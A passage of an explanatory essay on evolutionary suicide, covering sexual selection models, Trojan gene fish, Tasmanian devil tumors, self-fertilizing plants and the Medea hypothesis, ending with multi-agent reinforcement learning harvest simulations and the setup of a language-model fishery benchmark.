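The Irish elk, *Megaloceros giganteus*, was a giant deer that died out after the last ice age. Its males grew antlers weighing up to 40 kilograms, the largest of any known deer. Kokko and Brooks quote speculation from a 1970 book that the antlers made feeding difficult, and a claim from a web page that the last elk could no longer hold up their heads or got caught in trees.

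This explanation has the same weakness as any in which the trait harms only males. A male with smaller antlers would have fed better, lived longer and found many unmated females. Antlers could have evolved to a size that killed some males early, but probably not to a size that left too few males to breed.

More careful explanations involve the climate. In 1999 Moen and colleagues estimated how much energy the antlers took to grow, and suggested that the species could not evolve smaller ones fast enough when the climate changed about 10,600 years ago. Stephen Jay Gould had made a similar suggestion in 1974. If they are right, sexual selection produced the burden and the change in climate made it fatal, so the extinction was a failure to adapt rather than evolutionary suicide.

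Kokko and Brooks raise another possibility, that males ate the grass that females needed. They model deer on an island where grass grows at a fixed rate and each male eats 50% more than a female. If both sexes die at the same rate, the model gives about 223 of each. If males die at five times the rate of females, it gives about 429 females and 86 males, because fewer males leave more grass for females. Heavy losses among males can therefore make a population larger.

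If males instead ate three times as much as females and died at the same rate, the herd would have only about 140 of each sex. The more the males eat in this model, the smaller the herd gets, but it never reaches zero. Extinction would have required something else as well, such as a bad winter. Fossils rarely show why a species died out, so nobody can rule out that combination. The evidence supports the claim that the antlers took a lot of resources, and it is compatible with their having made a change in climate more dangerous, but it does not show that they alone drove the elk extinct.

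### Disasters and small populations

A change in the environment can do much more harm to a population that sexual selection has already altered. Kokko and Brooks model a population in which males with large antlers win more mates in ordinary years but always die in a disaster. A mutation for large antlers becomes established about once every 100 years and then takes 500 years to spread through the population.

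Frequent disasters protect the population by removing males with the mutation while they are still rare. If disasters come every 20 years on average, the chance that a particular gap between them lasts 500 years is about one in 70 billion, so some males with small antlers are practically always left to rebuild the population. If disasters come every 10,000 years on average, the mutation has about a 94% chance of taking over before the next one, which kills every male.

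This is not evolutionary suicide in the strict sense, because an outside event kills the population, as in the yeast cultures that cheaters had made less resilient. The model also assumes that the males who win mates are the ones who die in disasters. Kokko and Brooks point out that many animals grow smaller ornaments when they are in poor condition, which might let strong competitors survive hard times.

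Sexual selection can also put a population at risk by letting a few males father most of the young. Biologists measure this with the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. The standard formula is 4 times the number of breeding males times the number of breeding females, divided by the total number of breeders. If 5 males father all the young of 100 females, the effective size is about 19. Close relatives then mate more often, and their young tend to be less healthy and less fertile.

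Female choice can also reduce inbreeding. Inbred male black grouse perform poorly at display gatherings, and females avoid them. Guppies of both sexes prefer unfamiliar mates. Kokko and Brooks conclude that the overall effect on inbreeding is unknown. *Sexual selection and extinction* (Møller 2003) argues that models of extinction risk are inadequate if they leave out sex and mating systems.

### Genes that help sons and harm daughters

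The number of young in a population usually depends more on its females than on its males, so a trait that harms females is more dangerous to the population than one that harms males. Biologists call it sexual conflict when selection favors a trait that raises the mating success of one sex and harms the other. One form involves a single gene that both sexes inherit.

Kokko and Brooks give an extreme example, in which a gene variant makes males five times as successful at mating but causes females that carry it to have 70% fewer daughters. The variant spreads until 59% of the population has it, which lowers the average number of daughters per female by about 41%. If females without the variant have 1.75 daughters each, the population still grows by 2.7% per generation. If they have 1.65, it shrinks by about 3% per generation until it goes extinct.

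Nothing stops the decline, because the variant's success depends only on how common it is among competing males. Selection acts on it in the same way in a population of 50 as in one of 5 million. The argument about surviving males doesn't apply, because the males that carry the variant don't suffer the harm it causes.

Kokko and Brooks hold fecundity constant, but in most species females can raise more young when the population is sparse and food is plentiful. With these numbers, the population survives if unaffected females can then raise more than about 1.7 daughters each. A fish that lays hundreds of eggs may have plenty of room to raise more young, while a large mammal that bears one calf a year has much less. A variant with smaller effects may take over completely and do little harm. In another of their examples, males gain 50% and females lose 10%, so the variant spreads to every member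 of the population, but the population goes extinct only if females without the variant can raise no more than about 1.11 daughters each.

Species with separate male and female plants could face a similar problem. In a model by Vamosi and Otto, when insects are common, male plants evolve showier flowers than females. If the insects become scarce, the few that remain visit mostly male flowers, and the female plants set little seed. Vamosi and Otto speculate that extinctions of this kind could explain why wind pollinates most such species.

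### The Trojan gene

The best-known prediction of this type concerns genetically modified fish. In *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success*, Muir and Howard (1999) studied small fish called Japanese medaka that they had given a growth hormone gene. They proposed that such a gene could make males larger and more successful at mating while making their offspring less likely to survive. The gene would then spread through a wild population and destroy it, which they called the Trojan gene effect. In their best-known scenario, 60 modified fish join a wild population of 60,000, which dies out within about 40 generations.

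A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Suppose that fish with the gene are 30% less likely to survive to breeding age, and that the surviving males get four times as many matings as other males. While the gene is rare, its copies multiply each generation by

0.7 × (4 + 1)/2 = 1.75

where the 4 is for males and the 1 for females. When every fish has the gene, all the males are large and none has an advantage, but survival is still 30% lower. A fish without the gene cannot make a comeback, because its sons lose more in matings than its young gain in survival. The population then dies out if females would have raised fewer than about 1.43 daughters each without the gene. As with Kokko and Brooks's example, extinction depends on how much spare reproductive capacity the species has.

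Muir and Howard had measured only part of this in modified fish. Down To Earth's *Trojan fish?* (2000) reports that the fourfold mating advantage came from experiments with large and small unmodified fish. Muir and Howard had assumed that males with the gene would have the same advantage.

In *Transgenic male mating advantage provides opportunity for Trojan gene effect in a fish* (2004), Howard, DeWoody and Muir found that male medaka with a salmon growth hormone gene had an overwhelming mating advantage, and that the young of modified fish survived less well than those of ordinary fish. Both parts of the Trojan gene effect can therefore occur in one species, although no wild population has gone through the whole process.

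The result does not hold for all fish. *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* tested the paternity of 1,138 young and found that both large and small males fathered offspring. Carp spawn in groups, so a large male cannot easily keep others away. The paper also cites an experiment in which modified Atlantic salmon had a mating disadvantage. According to a 2001 Purdue News report on their later work, Muir and Howard thought most modified organisms posed little or no ecological risk.

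A growth hormone gene is inherited in the ordinary way, unlike the engineered mosquito driver, and its advantage has to come from mating. Anything that lets small males breed, as happens in carp, weakens that advantage.

### Harassment and the shortage of females

Males can also harm females directly, by injuring them during mating, transferring toxic seminal fluid or pursuing them so persistently that they cannot feed. *Sexual conflict and the tragedy of the commons* (Rankin, Dieckmann and Kokko, 2011) treats females as the shared resource. Each male gets more matings by harassing females, but all males lose when females die.

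Let F be the number of females, M the number of males and y the intensity of harassment. If equal numbers of sons and daughters are born and females have no resistance, the equations are:

dF/dt = ½bF − kyM − μ(M + F)F

dM/dt = ½bF − cyM − μ(M + F)M

Here b is the birth rate per female, and μ sets how strongly crowding raises the death rate. The harm from harassment is k for females and c for males. Each female's risk of dying from harassment is kyM/F, so it rises with the ratio of males to females.

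A male's mating success is proportional to y raised to the power u. If u is above 1, harassing twice as much brings more than twice as many matings. For a population that has settled, the equations give a selection gradient of

c(u − 1) + uμ(M + F)/y

This is positive for any u of at least 1, so males who harass slightly more always have the advantage.

The next table shows the effect on the population, calculated from the equations with the parameters Rankin and colleagues used in their simulations (b = 20, μ = 0.001, k = 1 and c = 0.8).

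| Harassment y | Females | Males | Males per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,438 | 4,539 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 3,844 | 4,049 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2,427 | 2,860 | 1.18 |
| 4.77 | 1,338 | 1,897 | 1.42 |
| above 4.775 | none | none | none |

As harassment increases, it kills more females than males, so each surviving female has more males pursuing her. Below the threshold, equal births of males and females limit this imbalance. Above it, each female death increases the risk to the remaining females by more than births can offset, until no females are left. The population still has more than 3,000 members just before the threshold, so the collapse is abrupt, as in most models of evolutionary suicide.

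Rankin and colleagues find that, with equal numbers of sons and daughters, extinction requires that the returns from harassment accelerate (u above 1) and that harassment harm females more than males (k above c). If it harms males more, their numbers fall faster than those of females, which leaves fewer males per female and reduces the harassment each female faces.

The result also requires a female's risk to depend on the ratio of males to females, even when both are very sparse. If her risk depended on the density of males instead, harassment would ease as the population shrank and could not cause extinction. Boldin and Kisdi found the same distinction for pathogens. The danger is probably greatest in animals that gather to breed, because a female meets many males even if the total population is small. Separate generations would reduce the danger, since each new generation starts with roughly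 equal numbers of males and females.

Females can escape by evolving resistance. In the model, resistance at level x reduces the harm from harassment by a fraction dx and fecundity by a fraction ax. It starts to pay when

d × k × y × M/F > ½ab

Suppose full resistance blocks all the harm (d = 1) and reduces a female's number of offspring by half (a = 0.5). The right-hand side is then 5. With the parameters in the table, the left-hand side reaches 5 when y is about 4.17, shortly before the threshold. If full resistance reduced her number of offspring by 70%, it would not start to benefit her until harassment had passed the threshold.

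Rankin and colleagues tested this in simulations that followed individual animals and their genes, running each case 25 times. When females had no effective resistance and harassment did males little harm (c = 0.8), all 25 populations died out. When harassment did males more harm (c = 1.2), 23 survived, with an average of about 970 animals at the end. When females could evolve resistance, all 25 populations survived even at c = 0.8, with an average of about 1,770 animals.

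These results make it plausible that resistance often prevents extinction, but in the runs where it did, females could become fully immune to harm. If males lose very little by harassing females, harassment becomes so intense that resistance no longer benefits females. Extinction is also more likely if males evolve faster than females. Selection among groups may help prevent extinction in some species. In water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams, aggressive males win more matings locally but do worse across connected groups as a whole because they harm females.

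### Experiments with lizards, flies and beetles

The closest animal evidence for the harassment model comes from the common lizard. Males bite females during mating, which scars their backs. Le Galliard and colleagues (2005) set up some populations with excess males and others with excess females. Rankin and colleagues report that more females died in the populations with excess males because males harassed them more. Le Galliard and colleagues projected that populations starting with excess males would die out within 40 years.

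The lizard experiment shows that harassment and a shortage of females can reinforce each other in a real animal. But the researchers chose the starting sex ratio, and the males' behavior had evolved long before, so the experiment doesn't show that selection would create the problem. The extinction was also projected rather than observed. Natural populations of the same species, with the same aggressive males, persist when the sexes are in better balance.

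An experiment with fruit flies provides better evidence that selection on males lowers the number of young a population produces. Holland and Rice (1999) kept flies monogamous for 47 generations, so males could no longer gain by harming their mates. Kokko and Brooks report that these lines evolved a higher net reproductive rate than lines in which males competed. The competing lines nevertheless survived.

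In flour beetles, sexual selection instead helped populations survive inbreeding. Lumley and colleagues (2015) kept some populations for years under strong competition for mates and others under weak or no competition. They then founded family lines from both groups and mated brothers with sisters in each generation. All the lines from populations with weak or no competition were extinct after 10 generations, while some of the lines from populations with strong competition were still alive after 20.

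Godwin and colleagues (2020) extended the test to other stresses. They compared beetle populations that had evolved under monogamy with populations in which females had several mates, and exposed both to poor food, heat and drastic cuts in population size. The monogamous populations, which had no history of competition for mates, were less resilient. The beetle experiments are strong evidence that past sexual selection can delay extinction, because they followed populations until many had died out. They don't show what would happen in a wild population where males continued to harm females during the crisis.

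### Comparisons between species

Researchers have also asked whether species with stronger sexual selection die out more often. The answers vary by animal group and by how studies define extinction.

The most direct evidence that sexual selection may raise extinction risk comes from fossil ostracods, small crustaceans with hinged shells. Males' shells often differ in size and shape from females' because they hold large reproductive organs. In *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, Martins and colleagues (2018) used this difference to estimate how much males invested in reproduction. Species with the highest investment had an estimated extinction rate about ten times that of species with the lowest. Unlike most comparisons, this one counts actual extinctions. But it cannot show whether males harmed females, diverted resources from other tasks or left their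 species less able to cope with a changing environment. Selection alone would have been enough to cause extinction in only some of these cases.

Color differences between the sexes are a common sign of sexual selection in birds. Doherty and colleagues (2003) found that North American species with such differences had a 23% higher rate of local extinction (disappearing from a survey area while surviving elsewhere). But they also moved into new areas more often, so the number of such species did not decline overall. Local extinction is a poor predictor of whether a species will die out if newcomers can replace the lost population.

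*Sexual selection and the risk of extinction in birds* (Morrow and Pitcher, 2003) compared the official threat status of 1,030 species with four measures of sexual selection. Only the measure of competition between the sperm of different males after mating was clearly related to extinction risk. The mating system and the two measures of competition before mating did not predict which species were under threat. A similar comparison in mammals found no relationship between extinction risk and either testis size or the difference in body size between the sexes. Threat status also reflects hunting and habitat loss, which can hide any effect of sexual selection.

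Kokko and Brooks describe a study by McLain and colleagues of birds that people had introduced to Oahu and Tahiti, where the birds faced unfamiliar conditions. Species with bright color differences between the sexes failed more often, and failures increased with the number of species already introduced. This fits the idea that sexual selection leaves a species less able to handle unexpected conditions or competitors. But in a study of recent population changes in European birds, also cited by Kokko and Brooks, color differences between the sexes were unrelated to how well species coped with human activity.

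### Why the results clash

Sexual selection can improve a population by removing harmful mutations, mainly through males that fail to mate. Suppose a mutation makes animals of both sexes 1% less likely to survive, and also makes the males that carry it 20% less successful at mating. Natural selection alone would reduce its copies by 1% per generation. With competition for mates, the reduction is about 11%. The population loses few offspring, because females mate with other males. The removal of harmful mutations probably explains much of the benefit in the flour beetles, because inbreeding exposes mutations that would otherwise have little effect.

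The same competition can favor males that injure their mates, and these injuries do reduce the number of offspring. A study's result may therefore depend on what it measures. Holland and Rice measured how much flies reproduced in the laboratory conditions the flies had adapted to. The beetle experiments measured survival under inbreeding and stress, when having fewer harmful mutations helps most. The two results are compatible, although the species also differ in how much males harm females.

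The effect of sexual selection on extinction risk depends on population size too. *Sexual selection can both increase and decrease extinction probability* (Martinez-Ruiz and Knell, 2017) simulated individual animals in changing environments. Sexual selection often raised the risk in small populations, which chance differences in births and deaths can wipe out, and lowered it in large ones, where faster adaptation mattered more. The effect also depended on fecundity, the type of environmental change, and how closely a male's ornament reflected his condition.

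The effect of sexual selection on extinction risk can also depend on the direction of environmental change. Svensson and Connallon model a population under frequency-dependent selection in an environment where the best trait value keeps shifting. If both push the trait in the same direction, the population adapts faster and is more likely to survive. If they conflict, or if frequency-dependent selection slows the trait's change, the population can tolerate only slower environmental change. For example, a female preference for large males would help the population if a colder climate favored large bodies, but hurt it if food shortages favored small ones.

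Candolin (2019), in *Sexual selection*, still lists sexual selection's overall effect on a population's viability as an open question. On the existing evidence, it affects extinction mostly by making a population more or less able to withstand other dangers. Harm to females is the most credible way for it to destroy a population on its own, but the known examples of such harm causing complete extinction are in simulations.

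## Has it happened in the wild, and why has life persisted?

Biologists have no undisputed case of selection driving a wild population extinct. When Parvinen and Dieckmann introduced the subject in 2013, they listed many models and one experiment, by Fiegna and Velicer, but no case from the wild.

To identify a case of evolutionary suicide in the wild, researchers would need to show that a trait spread because its bearers did better than others in the same population, and that its spread caused the decline. They would also need to rule out outside causes, such as a drought or a new predator, that would have destroyed the population even without the trait. Laboratory experiments can settle this with a comparison population that lacks the trait, but such a population is rarely available in the wild.

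### Cancer within a body

Cancer passes this test if a body counts as a population of cells. A mutation that lets a cell keep dividing when it should stop gives its descendants a growing share of the tissue, and selection among those descendants favors further mutations that speed up growth or help them evade the immune system. The tumor takes space and nutrients that the organs need, and when the body dies, the tumor dies too. Cancer kills millions of people a year, many of whom had no other condition that would have killed them at the time.

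But a body's cells are an unusual population. They all descend from one fertilized egg, and they would all have died eventually even without cancer. Only eggs and sperm carry a line of cells into the next generation, and most people who get cancer are past the age of having children. So cancer is good evidence that blind selection regularly destroys populations of cells in nature, but weak evidence that it destroys whole species.

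### The Tasmanian devil's tumor

A few tumors have outlived the animals they arose in. *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* notes that in dogs, Tasmanian devils and certain bivalves, cancer cells can pass from one individual to another and grow in the new host. *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)* counts 11 affected species so far and reports estimates that the true number is much higher.

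Tasmanian devils are carnivorous marsupials that bite one another when they mate and when they fight over carcasses. The bites transfer living tumor cells. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The devil in more detail* that the first such tumor arose in a single female, probably between 1982 and 1991. It kills nearly every devil that catches it and has spread across most of Tasmania. Devil numbers at nine infected sites fell by an average of 77%.

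Selection acts on the tumor, because tumor cells that reach new devils leave more descendants than those that don't. If the tumor killed the last devil, it would die out too, which would be evolutionary suicide by a parasite. The devils would have gone extinct from disease, since no devil gains anything from the tumor.

Early models predicted that outcome. They assumed that the tumor's spread depends mainly on the share of devils infected, because devils seek out mates however few are left. Boldin and Kisdi found that a harmful strain can destroy its hosts when it spreads this way. More recent studies found that the tumor also spreads less when devils are sparse. Storfer and colleagues describe two later models that simulate individual devils over 50 generations, or about 100 years.

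| Outcome after 50 generations | Model from 2019 | Newer model with coevolution |
|---|---|---|
| Devils survive and the tumor dies out | 57% | 27% |
| Both survive | 22% | 50% |
| Devils die out | 21% | 23% |

The newer model's published figures are 77% for devil survival and 50% for coexistence, and the 27% and 23% follow by subtraction. Devils survive about as often in the older model, at 79%. Storfer and colleagues treat the newer model as more hopeful because they compare its 77% with the older model's 57%, which leaves out the simulations in which both the devils and the tumor survived. The two models differ mainly in how often the tumor survives alongside the devils.

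Storfer and colleagues conclude that the tumor is unlikely to drive devils extinct, although they will probably not return to their earlier numbers. Infected females often live long enough to breed once more. Sick devils have less contact with others, and females' home ranges shrink and overlap less after the population declines. Some tumors have regressed without treatment. One analysis found evidence that devils and tumors are evolving in response to each other. Particular combinations of devil and tumor genes explained about 32% of the variation in how quickly devils became infected, compared with 12% for devil genes alone and 8% for tumor genes alone.

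The tumor's spread has also slowed. In two of its lineages, each infected devil once infected about 3.5 others and now infects about one. Critics showed that the analysis behind these estimates had overestimated the tumor's mutation rate, but the slowdown remained in a corrected version. The drop to one doesn't alone prove that the tumor has become milder, because each case leads to about one new case in any disease that is neither growing nor shrinking.

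*Boost or Bust?* describes devils as still declining across their range, with local losses of more than 80%. A second transmissible tumor, first detected in 2014, remains confined to the southeast of the island. In laboratory cultures it grew twice as fast as the first tumor and always displaced it, even when starting in the minority. Researchers are still testing whether this happens in the wild, and nobody knows how much of a threat the second tumor is.

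In the devil case, therefore, the tumor clearly benefits and clearly harms its host, but both populations still exist. Only tumor lineages have gone extinct so far. At one site, two of the original three lineages disappeared within 10 to 12 years.

### Dogs that specialized in meat

North America's fossil dogs are the best-known possible case of the same process acting over millions of years. More than 130 species in three subfamilies evolved there over about 40 million years, and two of the subfamilies are now extinct. Van Valkenburgh, Wang and Damuth (2004), in *Cope's Rule, Hypercarnivory, and Extinction in North American Canids*, argued that the success of individuals had led to the extinction of these two subfamilies.

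Cope's rule is the tendency of animal lineages to evolve larger bodies. According to Natural History's *How Dogs Came to Run the World*, a predatory land mammal heavier than about 45 pounds (20 kilograms) can't get enough energy from small prey and has to hunt larger animals. Its descendants then evolve teeth for slicing meat and lose their grinding surfaces, which rarely evolve again. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues argued that depending on large prey, which are less common, made these descendants more vulnerable to extinction. They reported that as two dog subfamilies became larger and more carnivorous, their species lasted for less time.

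Van Valkenburgh's later work with Balisi and Casey has weakened the claim. Their 2018 paper, *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, notes that the 2004 study had found no statistically significant correlation between a meat diet and how long species lasted. They doubled the number of species and found that the longest-lasting dogs, which survived for up to 13 million years, all had mixed diets. Among the more carnivorous half, more specialized species had shorter durations (p = 0.044), but this result is fragile because it excluded three specialists that had lasted between 6 and 9 million years. Specialized plant-eaters also tended to die out sooner, which suggests that any danger came from having a narrow diet rather than from eating meat.

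Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020) tested extinction more directly in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*. They classed 32 of 132 species as large meat specialists and compared the dogs that died out with the survivors at 17 points in time. The two groups differed significantly in size and diet at only one point, about 11,000 years ago, when the dire wolf and two other large species disappeared from North America. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh suspect human influence. For most of the record, large meat specialists died out at about the same rate as other dogs. The comparison might hide some extra risk to the specialists, because the other dogs included the short-lived plant-eaters.

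The two extinct subfamilies did evolve large meat specialists before they disappeared. But the earlier one had such species by about 28 million years ago and lasted until 14.8 million years ago, so many other things could have killed it in that time. Competition from other predators may have played a part. Cats reached North America about 10 million years ago, while the second subfamily was still alive. Changes in global temperature don't match the fate of either subfamily.

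Large size plausibly helped individual dogs, but this is inferred from bones. The harm appears in whole subfamilies but barely in species' extinction rates, and nobody has ruled out outside causes. So the dogs are at most a case of selection narrowing a lineage's options.

### Plants that fertilize themselves

The evidence is better for plants, partly because the same change has happened many times. Many plants carry genes that make them reject their own pollen, a system called self-incompatibility. A mutation can disable this system, and later evolution rarely restores it.

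An ordinary plant is the mother of its own seeds and, on average, the father of as many seeds on other plants. A mutant that fertilizes itself is both mother and father of its own seeds, and its pollen can still father seeds on other plants. While it is rare, the mutant passes on three sets of genes for every two from an ordinary plant, a 50% advantage. It loses this advantage only if its inbred seeds do less than half as well as other seeds. The mutant can also reproduce where it has no mates.

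Over time, however, self-fertilization tends to reduce a population's genetic diversity and ability to adapt, as *Mating system and speciation I* explains. This is why biologists have called self-fertilizing lineages evolutionary dead ends. Species that reproduce only this way are extremely rare and may not exist.

In 2010, Emma Goldberg and colleagues tested this in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes, potatoes and tobacco. They fitted rates of speciation and extinction to the family's evolutionary tree and found that species with self-incompatibility multiplied significantly faster than those without it. In UCSD's account of the work, the team's leader, Boris Igić, described "an apparently unending competition between these two reproductive strategies".

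An invented example shows how both strategies can persist in a plant family. Suppose that the speciation rate of outcrossing species, which reject their own pollen, exceeds their extinction rate by 0.10 per species per million years. Outcrossing species also become self-fertilizing at a rate of 0.05 per species per million years. For self-fertilizing species, extinction exceeds speciation by 0.05 per species per million years. The family then settles at one self-fertilizing species for every two outcrossing ones. Each self-fertilizing lineage tends toward extinction, but selection within outcrossing species keeps producing new ones, so self-fertilizing species never disappear from the family.

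Other plant families give some support. *How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?* reports that comparisons in at least four families found higher extinction rates in lineages that can fertilize themselves. Freyman and Höhna (2018) studied the evening-primrose family in *Stochastic Character Mapping of State-Dependent Diversification Reveals the Tempo of Evolutionary Decline*. They found that the loss of self-incompatibility first led to a burst of new species, and that extinctions outnumbered new species only after several million years. They estimate that long-established groups such as *Fuchsia* are now in decline.

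These extinction rates are mostly estimated from the shape of family trees, not from counts of extinct species. Self-fertilizing species tend to sit alone at the tips of a tree, as expected if their lineages died young. But *Multiple independent origins of auto-pollination in tropical orchids (Bulbophyllum)* points out that the same pattern can arise if the change to self-fertilization is rare or goes mostly in one direction. In primroses, a model that allowed for this gave self-fertilizing lineages a higher speciation rate and an extinction rate of zero. Later models of the nightshades also fit better when they include another, unidentified factor alongside the breeding system.

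Self-fertilization thus has the clearest individual advantage of any wild candidate, and there is reasonable evidence that it harms the lineage. It still falls short of evolutionary suicide, because a species with little genetic diversity probably dies out from a disease or a change in climate that it can't adapt to. *Approaches to Macroevolution* extends the term to selection that pushes a species into a state where chance events make extinction inevitable, and recommends revisiting cases such as large mammals and self-fertilizing plants under this looser definition.

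### Oxygen and the Medea hypothesis

The largest disaster that people have blamed on evolution is a global glaciation between about 2.3 and 2.2 billion years ago. In 2005, Robert Kopp, Joseph Kirschvink and colleagues argued that cyanobacteria had triggered it. These bacteria had evolved a form of photosynthesis that uses water, which is available almost everywhere, and releases oxygen as waste. The sun was fainter then, and methane in the air may have kept the planet warm. Oxygen destroys methane, and in their model the bacteria could remove enough methane to freeze the planet in as little as a million years.

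Photosynthesis clearly benefited each cell that used it, while the whole planet shared the cooling, as in a tragedy of the commons. Whether the bacteria caused the cooling is less certain. Some geochemists see traces of oxygen in much older rocks, which would mean that cyanobacteria had existed for hundreds of millions of years before the ice. Kopp and colleagues doubted those traces. The amount of methane in the air is also uncertain, and a fall in carbon dioxide could also have cooled the planet.

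Even if they were right about the cause, this was not evolutionary suicide, because cyanobacteria survived and are still abundant. The main victims would have been other microbes, including those poisoned by oxygen. The distinction matters because a population that destroys its own means of living eventually declines, whereas destroying something that only other species need does not slow it down, so selection can go on favoring the harmful trait indefinitely.

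In *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), the paleontologist Peter Ward generalized from the oxygen case to argue that life tends to destroy itself. He named the idea after the mother in Greek myth who killed her own children, and set it against the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth habitable. His examples include other global glaciations, and mass extinctions in which bacteria may have filled the oceans with poisonous hydrogen sulfide.

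Most of these examples involve harm to other species, while the bacteria that produced the poison thrived. Several also have a strong outside cause. For example, the worst mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, coincided with enormous volcanic eruptions that probably created the conditions for such bacteria to spread. Ward's examples are reasonable evidence that life doesn't reliably protect its surroundings, but poor evidence that it generally tends to destroy itself. Life has lasted more than three billion years, although that record is less reassuring than it looks.

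### Why lineages survive

Many harmful traits never become common, because they harm their carriers too much, other genes suppress them, or the damage falls on the carriers' relatives living nearby. Where these safeguards fail, life as a whole can still persist because it consists of many separate lineages. A mutation in one species of fish does not spread to beetles, and often doesn't reach the same species in the next lake.

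If each of 1,000 independent lineages had a 90% chance of destroying itself, the chance that all of them did so would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵. The survivors could then branch into new lineages and fill the vacated habitats. But this result depends heavily on the lineages being independent. Lineages that share an atmosphere can die together, so the oxygen case would be more worrying than the ruin of a thousand separate ponds.

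This process is selection between lineages, and it doesn't require individuals to restrain themselves. According to the LessWrong post *group selection update*, critics of group selection have often attacked selection between groups and selection between species as if they were the same. Williams's argument against restrained groups doesn't rule out that species die out at different rates because of their members' traits.

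However, *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that sorting among species is generally too slow to build anything as complex as a wing, because new species arise far less often than new organisms. Most groups also contain few species, which gives chance a larger role. Selection among organisms has had vastly more trials and has produced elaborate defenses against cancer, such as cells that kill themselves when their DNA is damaged. Selection among species can preserve those that happened to be safer, but it is much less likely to have built defenses against evolutionary suicide.

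### What survivors can and cannot tell us

It is hard to judge how common self-destructive lineages were, because the species alive today are the ones that have not destroyed themselves so far. If biologists find no evolutionary suicides among them, that could be because such extinctions are rare or because they are quick.

Suppose there are 1,000 species, and in every million years 100 of them evolve a trait that destroys them, while new species take their place. If each species takes 1,000 years to die out, then on average 0.1 species are dying out this way at any given time. A complete survey would have about a 90% chance of finding no case, even though a tenth of all species die this way every million years. If each species took a million years to die out, the same survey would find about 100.

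Slow cases are therefore far easier to find than fast ones. This may be why the candidates from nature are mostly dogs and plants whose supposed decline took millions of years, while the clearest laboratory cases took days or months. Fast cases could be common in nature and go unobserved, but the lack of observations isn't evidence that they are common.

The problem is worse for life as a whole. We can learn from fossils that a species died out, but if all life on Earth had ended, nobody would be here to notice. Any observer must live on a planet where life has lasted long enough to produce observers, so life's survival on Earth is weak evidence of how often life destroys itself on planets in general.

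Fossils do at least limit how often evolutionary suicide could have wiped out whole species. In the data of Balisi and colleagues, the median dog species lasted about 3.7 million years. If the risk of extinction were constant, about 17% of dog species would die out in any million years, and that would be the upper limit even if evolutionary suicide caused every extinction. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the data leave out extinct species known from a single site, many of which may have been short-lived. Fossils set no similar limit for local populations, which can vanish and be replaced by newcomers without leaving a trace.

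### How to measure the rate

To estimate how often evolutionary suicide happens, researchers would have to choose a set of populations in advance and follow all of them, including the ones that disappear. Populations in isolated ponds or on small islands would be suitable. Regular DNA samples would show whether a variant was spreading before a crash, and field records would help identify droughts, diseases and other outside causes.

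The strongest test would be to put the earlier variant back in the same place after the population had died out. If it thrived where the later one had failed, the surroundings alone could not have caused the extinction. Biologists could do this with some species, since they can hatch decades-old water flea eggs from lake mud and grow plants from stored seed.

A large study would be informative even if it found no cases of evolutionary suicide. If none of 300 populations destroyed itself in ten years, the rate would probably be below about 1% per decade, by the standard rule that the 95% upper limit is about 3/n when there are no cases in n trials. With 30 populations, the limit would be about 10%, so the process could still be very common.

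Laboratory experiments could answer part of the question sooner. *Parallels and promising directions* mentions an experiment by Michael Travisano and colleagues in which bacterial populations crashed more often as they adapted to a stressful environment. Repeating the experiment with many populations, no added cheaters and a more natural spatial structure would give a rate of evolutionary suicide under those conditions. Applying that rate to the wild would still require knowing how many natural populations live in similar conditions.

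## Do artificial agents that share a resource destroy it?

In computer experiments, artificial agents often exhaust a resource they share. But the agents rarely die out, because most experiments keep their number fixed whatever happens to the resource. Researchers can run the same population many times and know every rule it lives under, which is impossible with wild animals.

The agents' behavior can come from selection, trial-and-error learning, or deliberation. Under selection, strategies that earn more get copied more often. In trial-and-error learning, a single agent repeats actions that were rewarded before. Both processes are blind in that neither needs a forecast of what will happen to the resource. An agent that deliberates works out the likely consequences before it acts, so its failures are weaker evidence about blind processes.

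### Learning by trial and error

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which twelve agents collect apples on a map. Apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. In each time step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four are nearby, 5% if there are three or four, and 1% if there are one or two. If none are left nearby, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

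The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behavior to obtain more reward. Each was rewarded only for its own apples, and they couldn't communicate. An agent could "tag" another with a beam, which earned no reward but removed the tagged agent from the game for 25 steps.

For about the first 900 games, apples stayed plentiful. The agents first moved at random, then learned to head for dense patches and stopped tagging. By then they harvested so well that they stripped the map of apples, in some games before the halfway point. At the worst stage, they collected less than half as many apples per game as when they had moved at random.

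After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, because agents had learned that tagging a rival left more apples for themselves. With some agents always out of the game, the apples had time to regrow, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents harvested much less sustainably. Competition among consumers similarly eased the pressure on the resource in Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model.

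A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the learning method could produce restraint when one agent bore the whole loss from overharvesting. In another version, only one of the twelve agents could tag others. It drove them out of part of the map and kept the apples there healthy, while they depleted the apples elsewhere.

This is good evidence that blind learning can ruin a shared resource even as each agent becomes more skilled. The agents didn't go extinct, because they didn't need apples to survive and the apples were restored at the start of every game. They could therefore go through hundreds of collapses before learning how to prevent them, which a population that starved to death could not do.

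### Language models in charge of a fishery

Agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots, can discuss a shared resource and plan for it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested 15 such models in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons.

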